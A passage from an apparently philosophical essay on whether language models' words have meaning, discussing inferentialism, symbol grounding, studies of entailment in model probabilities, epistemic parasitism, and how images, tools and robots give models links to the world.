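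Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the formula on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using pairs of sentences already labelled for entailment. It identified entailments better than chance, and on the broadest sets of sentences it tended to improve with better models. But entailed sentences were usually more likely than others, the opposite of what the theory implied. The formula worked better in its original direction mainly for entailments that depend on "and" or "or".

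The researchers then searched real texts for sentences that the preceding five sentences entailed. They found at least 24 in every 10,000 sentences of Wikipedia and 188 in every 10,000 of a news collection, whereas perfectly Gricean speakers should produce fewer than one. People often state what they have already implied, for instance when they explain something.

The models' probabilities therefore reflect entailment. But the researchers knew which way to read the formula only because they could compare its results with the labels. Someone with only the probabilities couldn't tell whether entailed sentences should be rare or common, just as the matching programs had to be given the assumption that difference corresponds to difference. This is less of a problem for the models, because they don't use the formula. Current models usually answer correctly when asked whether one sentence follows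 from another, so a model can evidently learn much of a word's inferential role from text. But permuting what words refer to preserves entailment, so the role it learns doesn't determine what the word refers to.

### Norms in place of correspondence

Gubelmann goes further and argues that the grounding problem doesn't arise for language models at all. Harnad raised it against the theory that people think by manipulating symbols in an inner language. Nobody uses these inner symbols in conversation, so no custom can give them a meaning. In English, by contrast, "This is a dog" means something and "tkr br drkg" doesn't, because English speakers have norms for using the first and not the second. On this view, the problem arises for English only if we assume a correspondence theory, in which words have meaning because they map onto things. Gubelmann prefers Brandom's theory that meaning consists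 in norms of use. These norms leave patterns in what people write, and a model can learn the norms from those patterns.

He supports this with the success of language models. If correspondence theories were true, he argues, there should be linguistic tasks that text-trained models can't do, but models keep succeeding at tasks that people thought were beyond them. This counts against Bender and Koller, who made such a prediction, but not against Searle or Harnad, who were worried about systems that performed perfectly.

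Coelho Mollo and Millière think the vectors inside a model need grounding. Gubelmann also rejects this view, replying that we have no reason to treat the vectors as symbols. Fodor attributed an inner language to people to explain how they can produce endlessly many sentences and reason systematically. In 2024, Gubelmann saw no solid evidence that models could do either, but he accepted that he would have to reconsider if such evidence appeared. Models now reason deductively much better than they did then, so by his own standard the question is open again.

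Even if models contain no inner symbols, norms probably can't replace the relation between "dog" and dogs. Gubelmann says people use "this is a dog" to claim that the thing they are pointing out is a dog. Other people can hold a speaker to this norm only if they can perceive what she is pointing at. The adult who told Ana that a lamp post wasn't a tree had to see the lamp post. A community of thinkers who couldn't perceive or act might have norms for "and" and perhaps for numbers, but not for pointing out dogs. A theory based on norms therefore still needs a relation between words and things, although on such a theory the relation lies in what a whole community does, not in each word or speaker separately. Gubelmann acknowledges in an appendix that inferentialists need an account of observation statements, but he doesn't explain how a text-trained model could take part in making them.

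His theory helps explain how a model can use "dog" properly while relying on other speakers to recognize dogs, as Ben uses "elm" and relies on botanists to identify elms. But one can infer a norm without being subject to it, as a historian can work out a medieval guild's rules from its records without joining. Gubelmann himself says that following a norm requires being able to decide not to follow it, which for factual claims often means being able to lie. So a model might not be following the norms of English even if its sentences conform to them. He leaves open whether models understand language.

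### Whether a model makes assertions

Brandom's theory has led people to opposite conclusions about language models. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think the theory suits these models. Without being programmed with rules of logic, a model learns to go directly from "it is an apple" to "it is a fruit", with no separate premise that all apples are fruit. Sellars thought people infer this way too. The model learns "bachelors are unmarried" the same way it learns "brown cows are dangerous", so its training doesn't separate meanings from facts, and neither does Brandom. When a model processes "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", it connects "it" with "that pig" by relating words to each other, without looking at a pig. Brandom likewise explains talk of reference through such links between expressions.

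Arai and Tsugawa also find norms in fine-tuning. During this stage, people compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to score the preferred answers higher, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well without straying too far from what it would have produced before. Arai and Tsugawa regard bad ratings as sanctions, like those a community uses to enforce its norms. In their view, these exchanges with people determine what a model ought to say, and truth for a model is a matter of consensus.

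They imagine someone changing every "apples are red" in the training texts to "apples are rainbow-coloured". The model would probably repeat the change, which they take as evidence that models don't represent the world. But suppose the people rating the answers also agreed that apples were rainbow-coloured. On the consensus theory, the sentence would then be true, even though apples would look the same as before. It seems better to say that the model's sentence would be about apples, but false.

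Arai and Tsugawa also say that text-only models may fit hyperinferentialism but not strong inferentialism, and that the difference doesn't affect their analysis. But it limits what the analysis can establish, because Brandom himself rejects hyperinferentialism for words like "red". A model's good fit with that view therefore gives us little reason to think that its "red" means what ours does.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) denies that models take part in norms at all. For Brandom, speakers undertake commitments and answer for what they say. A bad rating changes a model's parameters, but the model doesn't take the rating as a reason, can't consider whether to accept it, and isn't responsible for what it does next. On this view, when a model produces "Paris is the capital of France", only the person who reads the sentence and relies on it makes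 a claim.

A legal case they discuss as an example of invented information also illustrates this point. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer about a refund for bereaved passengers that the airline didn't offer. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable, so the chatbot's sentence had created an obligation for the airline rather than for the chatbot.

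Still, a model can do much of what Brandom's parrot can't. If Ben asks why something is a tree, the model can answer that it is an oak. If he points out that it called the same thing a lamp post earlier, it can withdraw one of the claims. Floridi and colleagues think this isn't enough, because commitments presuppose conscious agency and mental states. Brandom can't easily agree, since he explains the content of thoughts through linguistic norms, not the reverse. For him, a commitment is a status that people attribute to each other. Whether a model has commitments then depends partly on whether people have good reason to treat it as answerable, and for now they hold companies and users to account for what it says.

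### Text whose authors have seen the world

If language models lack grounding, we need to explain why they do so well. Floridi and colleagues argue that models bypass the symbol grounding problem by using text written by people who have already solved it. These people's words have meaning because they have seen snow, grasped objects and argued with one another. Their writing contains patterns that reflect the world, and a model can exploit those patterns without any experience of its own. Floridi and colleagues call this epistemic parasitism.

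They describe it formally by comparing two ways to get from a question to a set of claims. A well-informed person can consult reliable sources and interpret them, or she can ask a model and interpret its answer. The model's answer is sound if it contains only claims she could have reached from the sources. The invented refund fails this test. So does correct programming advice from the customer-service chatbot of Klarna, a payments company, because nothing in the company's material supports it. The diagram of the two routes also has an arrow connecting people with the world through experience, but no such arrow for the model.

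This is a reasonable account of how a text-trained model's "snow" comes to refer to snow, and it agrees with the idea of derivative reference. But the diagram can't prove that a model lacks its own link to the world, because it assumes this from the start. The paper also concludes that models will inevitably invent things because they can't check their claims against the world. That is a fair worry about a model that works from its training alone. But people also invent things, despite having seen the world, and a model that can search for information can check some of its claims.

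The account also covers too many words. A model that proves a theorem about prime numbers isn't relying on what the people who wrote its training text saw, because nobody has ever seen a prime number. If inferential role is enough for "and", a model that has learned the role has no grounding problem to bypass. Floridi and colleagues reply to Piantadosi and Hill that people's conceptual roles are themselves grounded in experience and norms, so a model learns only shadows of meaning. For "snow", this is close to what Piantadosi and Hill accept, since they agree that a model lacks the parts of the role that come from seeing and touching, but the two sides disagree about whether to call the rest of the role meaning.

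### Images, tools and robots

Many current systems do more than exchange text with a user. They differ in the entry and exit moves they can make:

| System | Entry moves | Exit moves |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | None beyond reading what someone wrote | None beyond writing a reply |
| Model that accepts images | From a picture of an oak to "that is a tree" | None beyond a reply |
| Model that uses software tools | From a list of files to "the report is missing" | From "the report is missing" to creating the file |
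| Model that controls a robot | From a camera's signal to "a tree is blocking the path" | From that sentence to walking round the trunk |

Bender and Koller's argument concerns training on form alone, so it doesn't apply to a model that also trains on images or on the results of its actions. Gubelmann would regard these additions as useful engineering, not as the solution to a problem about meaning. Piantadosi and Hill think each addition makes a model's concepts richer, but that there is no point at which the concepts first become meaningful. They compare this to the discovery that water is H₂O, which added to people's concept of water when the word already had a meaning.

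Strong inferentialists have more reason to care about the differences. A program that only labelled pictures would be like Brandom's parrot, but a model can also draw conclusions from the label. Some evidence suggests that input from a scene affects a model's use of words in the right way. In 2025, Shuyu Wu and colleagues trained models on material that kept descriptions of the surroundings separate from ordinary language. A matching scene made the corresponding word easier for a model to predict, by more than could be explained by how often the words occur together. The researchers traced this effect to components that carry information from the scene to the prediction, and when they disabled some of these, the predictions got worse.

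Floridi and colleagues don't count any of this as grounding. They say that a picture of a coffee cup is a representation people made with a device, that search results and program output are only more content, and that robots process sensor data without experiencing anything. They also cite Cameron Jones, Benjamin Bergen and Sean Trott, who found that models trained on images still differ from people in how they respond to an object's possible uses and orientation. In 2023, Thomas Carta and colleagues trained language models by letting them act in an interactive environment and learn from the results. Floridi and colleagues accept that such training makes language fit action better in limited domains, but they don't think it amounts to grounding.

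The objection from Floridi and colleagues works for photographs that people chose and captioned, but it is weaker for a robot's camera, because light from the trunk reaches the camera without anyone describing the tree. The robot processes signals, but so does Ana's brain when light reaches her eyes, and we don't conclude that she is in touch only with signals. If the difference is that Ana experiences the tree, they are asking for consciousness. But Harnad's account of sensorimotor grounding doesn't require a robot to feel anything.

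A language model can use software tools through text alone. When it runs a command to list the files in a folder, the computer produces the list from the files themselves, not from anyone's description of them. If the model has written that a report is in the folder, the list can show that this is false, whatever its training texts contain. The model can then create the file, and the next list will include it. So a system that only reads and writes text can have both entry and exit moves for "file", though it has none for "tree".

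A robot can also have them for "tree", and if it learns from failures such as trying to pick apples from a lamp post, its states can come to track trees without anyone's approval. Harman could count this as a long-arm role, since his theory doesn't require norms. Brandom would also ask who is responsible if the robot reports that a tree is blocking the path and the path turns out to be clear. At present, the responsibility falls on the company that built the robot or the person who sent it out.
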